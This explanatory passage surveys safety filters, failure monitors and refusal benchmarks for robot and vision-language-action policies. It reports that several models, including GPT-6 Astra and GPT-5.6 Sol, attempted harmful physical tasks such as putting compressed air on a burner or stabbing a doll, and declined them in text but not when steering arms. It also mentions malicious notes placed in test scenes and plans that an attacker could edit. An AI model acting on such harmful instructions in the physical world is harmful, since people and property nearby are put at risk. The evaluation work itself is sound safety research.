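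TRUST raised the share of correct explanations from 76% to 90%. Collisions fell from 46 to 32 in 300 difficult scenes but rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588. The total for all 888 scenes fell only from 144 to 136, which could be chance. The researchers had defined the difficult scenes as those where the car without TRUST strayed furthest from the recorded route, so a second attempt at these scenes would tend to go better even without help. That can't fully explain the drop from 46 to 32, because choosing the best of four explanations in the same 300 scenes didn't reduce collisions at all.

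Developers have tried to train or design models so that their reasoning and actions agree. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), an earlier version of Alpamayo was rewarded in training for consistency between the two. Alpamayo 1.5 had further consistency training, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its text had three to five times as much effect as the earlier version's. It also had more data and a stronger language model, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. *dVLM-AD* (2025) uses a diffusion model that refines the explanation and the planned path together, and reports better consistency between them. *GRAVA* (2026) ends its reasoning with a compact planner action, which a fixed procedure converts into the path. That action therefore determines where the car goes, but the reasoning before it could still be wrong or irrelevant.

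### When the plan is wrong

A close link between plan and movement is useful when the plan is right, but a loose link can be safer when the plan is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since ORION tolerates errors in its text but the text doesn't explain its driving, whereas Alpamayo's text influences its driving and can cause a crash.

SEAL ties a robot's actions more closely to its stated plan. When Trinh and colleagues changed the object names in DeepThinkVLA's plans, the robot still did the original task 76.5% of the time. If SEAL had compared those movements with the changed plans, an accurate verifier would have rejected many of them, because turning on the stove doesn't match a plan about cream cheese. Someone who could edit the plan could therefore use the check to make the robot follow the edited version.

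The plan therefore needs its own check before SEAL uses it to judge movements, and TRUST attempts to provide one. A vision-language model labelled TRUST's training examples, marking a text as correct only if its statements about the scene were true and the behaviour it proposed was appropriate. In driving, TRUST flagged 86% of incorrect explanations and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones, with a similar model deciding which were correct. It increased Alpamayo's computing time by about 81%. In the mug example, a judge could reject the plan to move straight to the shelf only if it detected the glass and classified a spill as inappropriate.

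Even then, the protection would depend on learned models that can all miss the same glass. *Commit2Drive* observes that guaranteed constraints in driving come mainly from rule-based programs and shields outside the VLA, which can block an action regardless of the plan.

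## How can a learned safety value veto an action?

A shield that can block an action regardless of the robot's plan needs a rule for when to intervene. Intervening once a glass is already falling is too late, but blocking every movement near a glass may keep the robot from ever reaching the shelf. Under Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, the shield intervenes at the last moment when the robot can still avoid failure.

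The method starts with a margin, l(z), which is negative when state z is a failure and positive when it is not. For an obstacle, the margin can simply be the distance to it. The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from z if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = min( l(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) )

Here f(z, a) is the state that follows action a. The maximum selects the safest next action, and the minimum makes V reflect the least safe point along the trajectory. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

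Unlike in a task value function's sum of rewards, nothing that happens later can cancel a spill.

### A cart near an edge

Suppose a cart is at distance d from the edge of a table and moves towards it at speed v. At each step, the cart changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, then moves a distance equal to its new speed. The margin is d, so the cart is still safe at d = 0 and fails when d is negative.

At d = 3 and v = 3, braking is just enough. The cart slows to 2 and reaches d = 1, slows to 1 and reaches d = 0, and then stops. Its lowest margin is 0, so V = 0. At d = 2 and v = 3, the same braking takes it to d = 0 and then d = −1, so V = −1. The cart is still two units from the edge, but no action can stop it in time. In general, a cart that brakes from speed v travels another v(v − 1)/2 units, so V = d − v(v − 1)/2 when v is at least 1.

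A safety filter uses V to check each proposed action. It works out the next state and allows the action if V is at least 0 there. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action, which is always the one with the highest safety value. For the cart, that means braking.

| Proposed action | Next state from d = 6, v = 2 | V | Next state from d = 5, v = 2 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | d = 3, v = 3 | 0 | d = 2, v = 3 | −1 |
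| Hold speed | d = 4, v = 2 | 3 | d = 3, v = 2 | 2 |
| Slow down | d = 5, v = 1 | 5 | d = 4, v = 1 | 4 |

The filter allows the cart to speed up at d = 6 and vetoes the same action at d = 5. A check of only the distance after the next step would allow both, since the cart would still be on the table.

After speeding up at d = 6, the cart has to brake at every step until it stops. The filter allows the action only because the fallback policy can still stop the cart before the edge. If the brakes are weaker than in the model, the cart goes over the edge even though the filter applied its rule correctly.

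### Learning the safety value from images

The cart has two state variables and a known formula for its movement, so a computer can find V by dividing each variable into, say, 100 values and solving the recursion for all 10,000 combinations. This method doesn't work for a robot that sees a bag of sweets through a camera. Nobody has a formula for how the sweets move, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

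*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore introduces a Latent Safety Filter, in which every part of the calculation is learned from recordings. Here z is a latent state computed from camera images, and a world model like FOREWARN's replaces f.

A failure classifier supplies the margin, l. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training reduces max(0, δ − l) for safe images and max(0, δ + l) for failed ones, where δ is a small positive number. The loss reaches zero once safe images score above δ and failed ones below −δ. Labelling a picture of sweets spilled on a table is much easier than writing an equation for a spill.

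The safety value and the fallback policy then come from reinforcement learning on futures that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more. For this step, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted recursion from earlier work by Fisac and colleagues:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min( l(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) )

With γ below 1, the recursion has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it. The recursion approaches the original one as γ approaches 1, but a low γ gives too much weight to the present margin. For the cart at d = 2 and v = 3, the discounted value is about −0.96 with γ = 0.99, close to the true −1. With γ = 0.6 it is +0.44, so a filter would treat a cart that is certain to fall as safe.

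At run time, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If the safety value V of that state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for that step. The threshold was 0.4 in a simulated block task and 0.3 on a real arm, which leaves some room for errors in the learned value.

The filter needs only the proposed action, so it can check actions from any policy or from a person controlling the robot remotely. The tests used policies much smaller than a VLA, as well as human operators.

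### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The fallback policy learned from images avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states where doing so was possible. A version that received the car's true position and heading avoided one from 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have made the task impossible. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

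The task policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it toppled one in 36% of 50 runs and succeeded safely in the other 64%. With the filter, it toppled a block in 20% of runs and succeeded in 80%, so every run without a toppled block completed the task. With so few runs, though, chance could explain the improvement. A rival filter, SQRL, estimates the risk of a violation instead of the lowest margin. With SQRL, a block toppled in 28% of runs at a risk threshold of 0.1 and in 22% at 0.05, but at the 0.05 threshold, 70% of runs ended with the green block still on the table.

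A real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,000 random movements, 150 safe grasps and 150 spills. To get a policy that reliably made mistakes, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. This policy spilled Skittles from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out.

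A second policy, trained on good grasps, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter doesn't seem to interfere with a policy that already grasps well. For the weaker policy, the researchers reported spills but not how often the robot still lifted the bag. That omission matters because a filter can prevent every spill by stopping the robot from lifting the bag at all.

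The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight. The image encoder probably recognised them as bags of sweets, but the world model had never learned how these bags move.

### What a veto costs the task

A later paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), measured both spills and completed lifts on the same kind of task, using a policy trained on safe and unsafe demonstrations. The policy ran 20 times from each of three starting positions. It always spilled from the first, never from the second, and sometimes from the third.

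| Method | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter, which works like the Latent Safety Filter, made the robot stall where it would otherwise have spilled. This clearly improved safety but did not make the robot more useful. From the third starting position, the filter also reduced safe lifts from three in 20 to one.

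The robot can stall because the fallback policy takes the safest action and ignores the task. When the original policy regains control, it proposes the same unsafe lift, and the filter blocks the lift again. In the cart example, the filter at d = 5 replaces speeding up with braking, although holding the speed would also be safe.

LatentCBF looks for the smallest change that is safe enough. It turns the safety value into a control barrier function, a function B that is positive in safe states and that the robot must not let fall too quickly. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

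B(next state) ≥ α × B(current state)

where α lies between 0 and 1. For the cart at d = 5 and v = 2, V is 4. If B = V and α = 0.5, the next value must be at least 2. Holding speed gives exactly 2, so the filter chooses that instead of braking. At d = 6, V is 5 and the next value must be at least 2.5, so the filter already prevents the cart from speeding up. It intervenes earlier than the switching filter but changes the action less.

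The original learned value isn't suitable for this because a classifier's scores jump from clearly safe to clearly failed, so many different actions appear equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues added a penalty for steep changes in the margin, which needs no extra labels. Without this penalty, the new filter stalled as often as the switching filter.

They also changed the value function's training data. Normally, most of this data comes from the fallback policy's cautious actions and includes few of the lifts and drags that a task policy proposes, so they took half the data from a task policy. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, a version trained without this mixture moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials.

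On the robot, LatentCBF scored up to 7,600 sampled actions in about 10 milliseconds. This resembles best-of-N selection, except that LatentCBF uses the safety value to rule out actions, then picks the remaining one closest to the policy's own action. If no action passes, LatentCBF rejects them all and the robot uses the fallback policy.

Safe lifts doubled, but this result depends on the three starting positions, which the researchers chose to produce different behaviour. The entire gain came from the two positions where the policy tended to spill. From the third, the robot still stalled in 60% of trials, partly because the filter moved it into situations missing from the policy's demonstrations.

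### A picture of what to avoid

A Latent Safety Filter protects against only the kind of failure its classifier was trained to detect. If the user later wants to keep objects off a different part of the table, someone has to label new images and train the safety value again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome while the robot is running.

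AnySafe encodes the picture as a latent state c and uses similarity as the margin:

l(z; c) = −similarity(z, c)

The similarity lies between −1 and 1. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.8, for example, every state with a similarity of at least 0.8 is a failure.

Two pictures can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the position of the arm, so Agrawal and colleagues train a small network to keep only the features that matter for the failure. In the real-robot test, these were the positions of the objects on the table. In a simulated car test, the fallback policy stayed safe for 92% of starting states with this network and 84% without it.

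During training, AnySafe treats random images from the recordings as possible failures, so the safety value learns to depend on the specified failure, c. A filter trained on a single fixed obstacle scored 91% on the same test, so letting the failure vary seems to reduce performance only slightly.

The threshold δ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from held-out examples. People label whether pairs of images show the same failure, and the method chooses δ to catch a required share, such as 90%, of the pairs that do. Changing the labelling rule also changes how cautious the robot is, without retraining the safety value. When positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres were labelled as the same failure, the car's average closest approach was 0.38, 0.48 or 0.57 metres, respectively.

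A real robot arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards regions that the user had ruled out with a picture. With AnySafe, the objects were closer than allowed in less than 2% of recorded states. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse because the user's regions didn't always match their training regions. When the user's picture showed a place between two of the training regions, none of the fixed filters detected the danger.

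In the mug and glass example, a user could give AnySafe a picture of the glass lying on its side. But the picture has to resemble something in the world model's training data. A network trained to compare positions may also fail to distinguish a tipped glass from an upright one, so somebody would first have to label examples of tipping.

### When the world model is wrong

All these filters depend on predictions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a world model trained without recordings of a car entering a forbidden area. When the car drives in, the model's next predicted image shows it jumping to a safe place. A safety value trained on such predictions classifies driving into the area as harmless.

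Their filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar situations as failures. Several small networks, trained separately on the same data, predict the next latent state. Where they have seen enough data, they should agree. Their disagreement, u, enters the margin:

l_new = min( l(z), κ(ε − u) )

Here ε is a threshold from conformal prediction and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even if the predicted image looks safe. The recursion carries the negative margin back to earlier states, so the fallback policy learns to turn away before the robot reaches the unfamiliar situation.

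In simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

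UNISafe prevented failure in a further tenth of the runs, but more than half of those runs ended with the task unfinished. It also overrode the policy in 38% of cases, compared with 7% for the Latent Safety Filter. The cruder version, which didn't separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness in the movement, had slightly fewer failures, but its vetoes lowered the success rate below that of the unfiltered policy.

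The networks can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car on a slippery patch that was absent from the training data and made the car move 1.5 times as fast as normal. The networks' disagreement hardly changed there, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At each step, they compare the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the new image. Recent errors set a radius q around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius:

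V_cautious = min V(z), over all z within distance q of the predicted state

Suppose recent predictions of the cart's distance from the edge were wrong by up to 1. At d = 6 and v = 2, the model predicts that speeding up leads to d = 3 and v = 3, where V = 0. But the true distance could be 2, where V = −1, so the filter now vetoes the action. If the predictions become accurate again, the radius shrinks and the filter intervenes less. A fixed upper limit keeps the radius from growing until every action looks dangerous.

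One of their simulations closely resembles the mug-and-glass example. A Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one run, the ordinary Latent Safety Filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, whereas the cautious filter pulled the arm back earlier. With the world model's natural errors, the cautious filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods. When the researchers changed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe failed least often but frequently stalled. The cautious filter completed more tasks than UNISafe, but it left more unfinished than it had with the natural errors alone, because the task policy had never learned to resume after a retreat.

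They also ran 480 tests on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When images were delayed, the cautious filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best filter. The extra calculation raised the filter's time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a robot that takes 15 commands a second.

This approach becomes more careful only after an error appears. The car on the slippery patch had time to react before it reached the obstacle, but the correction comes too late if the first sign of a wrong prediction is a glass already falling.

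### Barrier functions on a VLA

A robot that can measure where objects are doesn't need a learned safety value to avoid collisions. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a control barrier function with explicit geometry to π0.5, in a system called AEGIS.

A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detection model finds that object in the image. Depth measurements from two viewpoints then give a cloud of points on its surface, and a program fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the robot's gripper. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

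AEGIS then finds the action closest to the VLA's own that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −10h

where ḣ is the rate at which the distance changes. At a distance of 2 centimetres, the gripper may approach at no more than 20 centimetres per second. At half a centimetre, the limit is 5 centimetres per second, and at zero it may not approach at all. The calculation takes about 0.4 milliseconds. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged.

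Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or directly in the robot's path, and ran 1,600 episodes. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because a toppled obstacle often hid or blocked the object the robot needed. But in the group of longer tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observed that avoiding an obstacle can lift the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, where the VLA may behave erratically.

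Collisions still happened in almost a third of episodes. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object or the detector located it badly. The program also discards the most distant fifth of the points to remove noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. AEGIS guards only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something. In the mug example, a mug that sticks out below the gripper's fixed ellipsoid could hit the glass while the gripper stays clear. The mathematical guarantee covers only the two ellipsoids and assumes they enclose the real objects.

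Two other papers build on this design. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition while the VLA is still generating an action chunk, as the guidance methods do with task scores. It reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on the same benchmark. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) guides the robot back to its task after it avoids an obstacle, and reports more collision-free runs and more completed tasks than AEGIS.

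### Spills, collisions and examples of failure

A barrier function built from distances can express "stay away from the glass", but not "you may touch the glass as long as it doesn't fall". A rule against touching the green block's neighbours would have made it impossible to lift the block. Some semantic rules, such as not carrying water above a laptop, can be translated into geometry, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that used barrier functions for similar constraints. A rule against spilling sweets from a soft bag is much harder to translate, because a spill depends on how the bag folds and how the sweets slide.

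A learned safety value can cover a spill if a person can recognise one in an image. In exchange, it needs examples.

| Filter | How people define failure | What it covered in tests | Examples of failure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Safety Filter | Labelled images | Toppled blocks, spilled sweets | 150 spills among 1,300 recordings |
| AnySafe | A picture, supplied during use | Objects in a forbidden region | 300 recordings labelled with object positions, not failures |
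| UNISafe | Labelled images and unfamiliarity | Toppled blocks, a collapsed tower | 90 collapses among 720 recordings |
| Cao and Bansal's filter | Labelled images | A toppled vase, a dropped tomato | 150 failures among 500 recordings for the tomato |
| AEGIS | Distance between two shapes | Collisions of the gripper | None, but it needs depth cameras and object detection |

UNISafe comes closest to learning a safety value without examples of failure. In a simple car simulation, it learned from 1,000 safe drives and still identified most of the forbidden area, because every drive into that area was unfamiliar. This approach worked less well on the three stacked blocks, where a filter trained only on successful runs had a failure rate of 28%, compared with 20% for UNISafe trained on both successful and failed runs. A filter can't learn from successful runs alone which unfamiliar movements are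 harmless.

The robot must also be able to sense the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that a learned safety controller can behave unsafely when the latent state lacks the information that defines the danger. An ordinary camera doesn't show whether a drink is hot, so a filter trained on its images could treat cups of cold and boiling water alike.

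To protect the glass beside the shelf, a developer could record a few hundred spills with plastic cups of water and train a filter that lets the robot touch the glass lightly but not make it fall. The bags of M&M's suggest that this filter might fail with a taller or heavier glass. Nobody can collect such recordings of people being injured, so a filter to prevent injuries would have to rely on simulated injuries, substitutes such as dummies, or a rule about distance and speed.

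## When should a check stop the robot or call a person?

Suppose someone pushes the glass against the shelf, so that every path the policy proposes for the mug would knock the glass over. A verifier that ranks 50 candidates still picks the bad path that scores slightly better than the rest. To reject them all, a check needs an absolute standard, such as a minimum score. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but can lift a dangerous path above that minimum, so a score that works well for choosing between paths may be useless for deciding when to stop.

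The robot also needs an alternative when no candidate passes. In the *Verify2Act* tests, the robot carried out plans that the critic had never approved. Latent safety filters switch to a learned fallback policy. A robot can also halt, attempt a recovery movement or call a person.

### What a failure monitor measures

A failure monitor computes a score throughout a run and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. An early example is Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to *Progress Probes P²* (2026), Sentinel tests whether the policy's actions are consistent and also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress.

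Ali, Patlin and colleagues (2025), in *EVE*, use a consistency test of this kind. Their diffusion policy plans 16 steps and executes eight before planning again, so the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the run is going well, the two should describe similar movements. The program draws 20 samples from the policy and measures how far the old and new plans differ, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A common form is

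MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are movements from the old plans, y and y′ are movements from the new ones, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical movements and approaches 0 for very different ones.

If all the old plans pass an obstacle on the left and all the new ones pass it on the right, the result is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which suggests that the policy is erratic. If half the plans in each set go left and half go right, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would often raise an alarm in the second case, although both detours are still good.

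After an alarm, EVE calls a large vision-language model, which would take too much compute to run at every step. One version of the verifier picks from five clearly different movements that the policy proposed. Another picks from a fixed list of simple movements, which gives it an alternative when all the policy's candidates are bad. EVE then guides the policy's denoising towards the chosen movement, but only once per run, so it can't respond to a second failure.

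A consistency test can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, because the old and new plans agree even if both take the mug into the glass. Sentinel's progress check can catch some of these failures, such as an arm that keeps pushing against a drawer. But it may not protect the glass either, because a mug moving towards the shelf is making progress. According to *ReAP* (2026), many monitors of this kind rely on models with billions of parameters, which struggle to distinguish successful runs from failed ones when the two look similar.

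Monitoring the policy's internal features takes less compute, because the policy has already produced them. A monitor called SAFE trains a classifier on these features to predict whether a run will succeed. *Progress Probes P²* finds that linear probes, which are weighted sums of the features, can accurately estimate task progress from the features of π0.5. The probes learn from demonstrations, so they need no recorded failures. If the estimate stays at 40% while the arm keeps moving, the robot is probably stuck. But, like the small verifier of Hsieh and colleagues, these monitors can miss whatever the policy's own vision misses.

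### Detecting failures with RoboMonitor

In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses only the instruction and recent camera images, so it works with any policy. It estimates the robot's current phase of the task, the probability that something has failed and whether the task is complete. The researchers first trained it on 25 hours of robot recordings without failure labels, partly by having it predict how the scene would change after each recorded command, and then on a much smaller set of labelled runs.

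They tested it in a system that starts a prepared recovery movement after each alarm.

| | Packing reels, real robot | Sorting tools, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures during the trials | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| False alarms that started a recovery | 0 | 0 |
| Successful recoveries | 13 | 11 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |

The results are good, but the samples are small. The check detected 15 of 18 failures on the real robot, so a rough 95% interval for its detection rate is 61% to 94%. Even with no false alarms in 80 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4 per 100.

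A harder test on recorded runs gave more mixed results. Ajith and colleagues measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are genuine, averaged over thresholds that catch progressively more failures. RoboMonitor scored 72% for failures after training on 100 labelled runs. After training on 52 runs, it scored 46%, while a competing model, Robometer, scored 59%. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which received a few labelled examples but no further training, scored 33%.

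For preventing harm, warning time matters as much as detection rate. RoboMonitor detects failures such as missed grasps and dropped objects, but its designers report no warning time before a failure. Each prediction takes 180 to 200 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 25 centimetres per second travels up to 5 centimetres. An alarm can therefore arrive soon enough for the robot to repeat a missed grasp but too late to stop it hitting a glass 3 centimetres away. Predictive scores can give earlier warning. In the simulated block test by Nakamura and colleagues, the safety value turned negative 14 steps before the classifier detected the fallen blocks.

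### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Ali and colleagues set their MMD threshold at 0.48 or 0.7, depending on the task, after trying it on some of the training episodes. Tuning like this can work well but doesn't bound the number of false alarms. Conformal prediction does bound it, as long as the robot's new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Suppose a developer records 19 successful runs and notes the highest alarm score in each. In increasing order, the last four values are 0.58, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.83. To limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the developer takes the value at position

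k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

where n is the number of runs, α is the permitted rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The 18th value is 0.66, so the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.66.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19 from lowest to highest. It exceeds 0.66 only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. A limit of 5% would give a threshold of 0.83. A limit of 1% would need at least 99 runs, because 19 are too few to estimate how often such rare scores occur.

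The developer has to use each run's highest score because a monitor checks many times per run. With a 10% false-alarm rate per check and 50 independent checks, 99.5% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new runs could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. This assumption fails if the old runs were recorded in one kitchen and the robot then moves to another with different lighting. The scores there may be higher, causing more false alarms, or lower, causing more missed failures. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) proposes monitors that keep learning after deployment, which could help them adapt. But if learning changes the scores, the developer has to reset the threshold using new runs.

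Even under unchanged conditions, the 10% limit holds only on average across the sets of 19 runs the developer might have recorded. About 8% of such sets would give a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 20%. Recording more runs reduces this variation.

Even a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy the limit, but it would catch only about one failure in ten. To limit missed failures, the developer can apply the same method to failed runs. With 19 of them, setting the threshold at the second-lowest peak score limits missed failures to 10%, again on average and under the same assumption. If that score is 0.50, no single threshold satisfies both limits, because one requires an alarm at 0.50 and the other requires none below 0.66. The developer then has to accept more errors or find a better monitor.

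### When to ask for help

Conformal prediction can also help decide when a robot should ask a person. Ajith and colleagues suggest it as future work for RoboMonitor and cite *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), which applies the idea to language-model planners. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* makes asking an option in policy steering.

Suppose a verifier gives each possible action a probability of being right. The developer collects 19 scenes, has a person mark the right action in each, and records 1 minus the verifier's probability for that action. If the 18th smallest value is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25.

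In a new scene, the verifier assigns a probability of 0.55 to the short path, 0.35 to the longer path and 0.10 to waiting. Two actions remain, so the robot asks a person. If the probabilities are instead 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only one action remains and the robot takes it without asking. Under the same assumption as before, the remaining actions include the right one in at least 90% of scenes on average.

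Even within the limit, the robot can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. In 100 scenes, for example, it could act alone 20 times and be wrong in 10 of them. The method also needs "none of these" among the possible answers. Otherwise, it assumes that a good action exists, which is false when every path hits the glass.

Calling a person helps only if they have time to answer and know something the robot doesn't. If one operator supervises 20 robots that each do 30 tasks an hour, a 10% false-alarm rate produces up to 60 unnecessary calls an hour. An operator with one minute per call may start approving requests without looking closely.

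### Refusing a harmful task

A failure monitor usually does not check whether the task should be done. If a user tells the robot to put a phone in a bowl of water and the robot succeeds, such a monitor raises no alarm, even though the phone is ruined.

Robocurve, a company that tests robots, used a benchmark called RoboHarm to measure how often models refuse harmful tasks. Its five instructions include putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing an object that turns out to be a baby doll. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports the results of 300 trials on real arms in September 2026. The models tested included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which are general-purpose models that controlled the arms directly, and MolmoAct2, a model built for robots.

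| Model | Refused, of 100 | Attempted, of 100 | Completed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Of the three models' 22 refusals, 20 were Fable's on the doll task. The 97% in the headline matches Astra's attempt rate, while the rate across all three models was 83%. MolmoAct2's low completion rate reflects a lack of skill, which isn't reliable protection because a better version might complete more of the harmful tasks.

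*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same five tasks, found that models refuse much less when they control a robot than when they answer in text. The seven general-purpose models it tested refused 73% of text requests but only 18 to 25% of trials in which they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six models refused 18% of 612 trials when they commanded gripper positions. Three of them also commanded joint angles and refused 41% of those 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when it controlled the real arms.

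Missing information doesn't fully explain the gap. Given a list of the objects, the models refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples when they had to describe their plan in text, but never when they controlled the simulated arm. They also rarely stopped after starting a task. Only 12 of 214 refusals on the real robot came partway through, and in 11 of those the first image already showed the sign of danger.

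A simple remedy is to ask the model about the task before it starts moving. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a small arm in three harmful household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model did not refuse in any of the 15 trials and completed the harmful task in four. When Grover showed the same model the starting images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true rate of catching harmful instructions could be as low as about 80%.

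The programme controlling the arm repeatedly asked the model for the next movement towards the user's goal. It let the model give up on an impossible task but offered no explicit option to decline a harmful one. Only three of the model's 464 responses in these trials mentioned the harm. Grover's question makes the model consider the harm when deciding, but he tested it on recorded images and with hazards that were clear from the wording. Asking it only once at the start would also miss a cat that jumps into the basket later.

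### Three gates in LEASH

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds checks at three points. A general-purpose model acts as the planner, and a faster decision model scores each proposal's safety from 0 to 1, using the current images and 13 written safety rules. The proposal passes if its score exceeds the check's threshold.

| Gate | What it checks | Threshold | What happens after a rejection |
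|---|---|---|---|
| Task gate | The user's instruction, before planning | 0.5 | The task ends |
| Action gate | Each proposed movement or skill | 0.5 | The planner looks again and revises its plan |
| Commit gate | Opening the gripper or pouring during a longer skill | 0.3 | The operation stays blocked and the planner chooses another step or ends the task |

Suppose the robot carries a cup of water to a coaster, with a laptop in between. The task gate should accept the instruction, and the action gate should reject the route over the laptop. The commit gate should check the coaster again just before the gripper opens, because a hand or a phone could have appeared there during the movement. The commit gate has the lowest threshold, which is odd because a low threshold lets more through and the operations it checks are the hardest to undo. But the scores at different gates may not be directly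 comparable.

The researchers tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Some tasks give the robot an instruction that is harmful in itself. Others require a safer route, introduce a sudden hazard, place a malicious note in the scene, or require the robot to remember an earlier warning, such as one about an allergy. Four models ran each simulated task three times.

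| Planner | Harm, alone | Harm, with LEASH | Safe success, alone | Safe success, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

On a real arm, each model ran the 13 tasks once. With LEASH, harmful runs fell from two to none for Astra and for Gemini, from three to none for Claude Opus 5.5, from five to none for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from ten to five for Grok 4.7. Thirteen runs without harm are encouraging, but a model with a true harm rate of 20% would still produce that result about one time in 18.

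"Harm" here includes danger without damage, such as carrying milk over a power strip. The rates therefore overstate how often something broke or someone would have been hurt.

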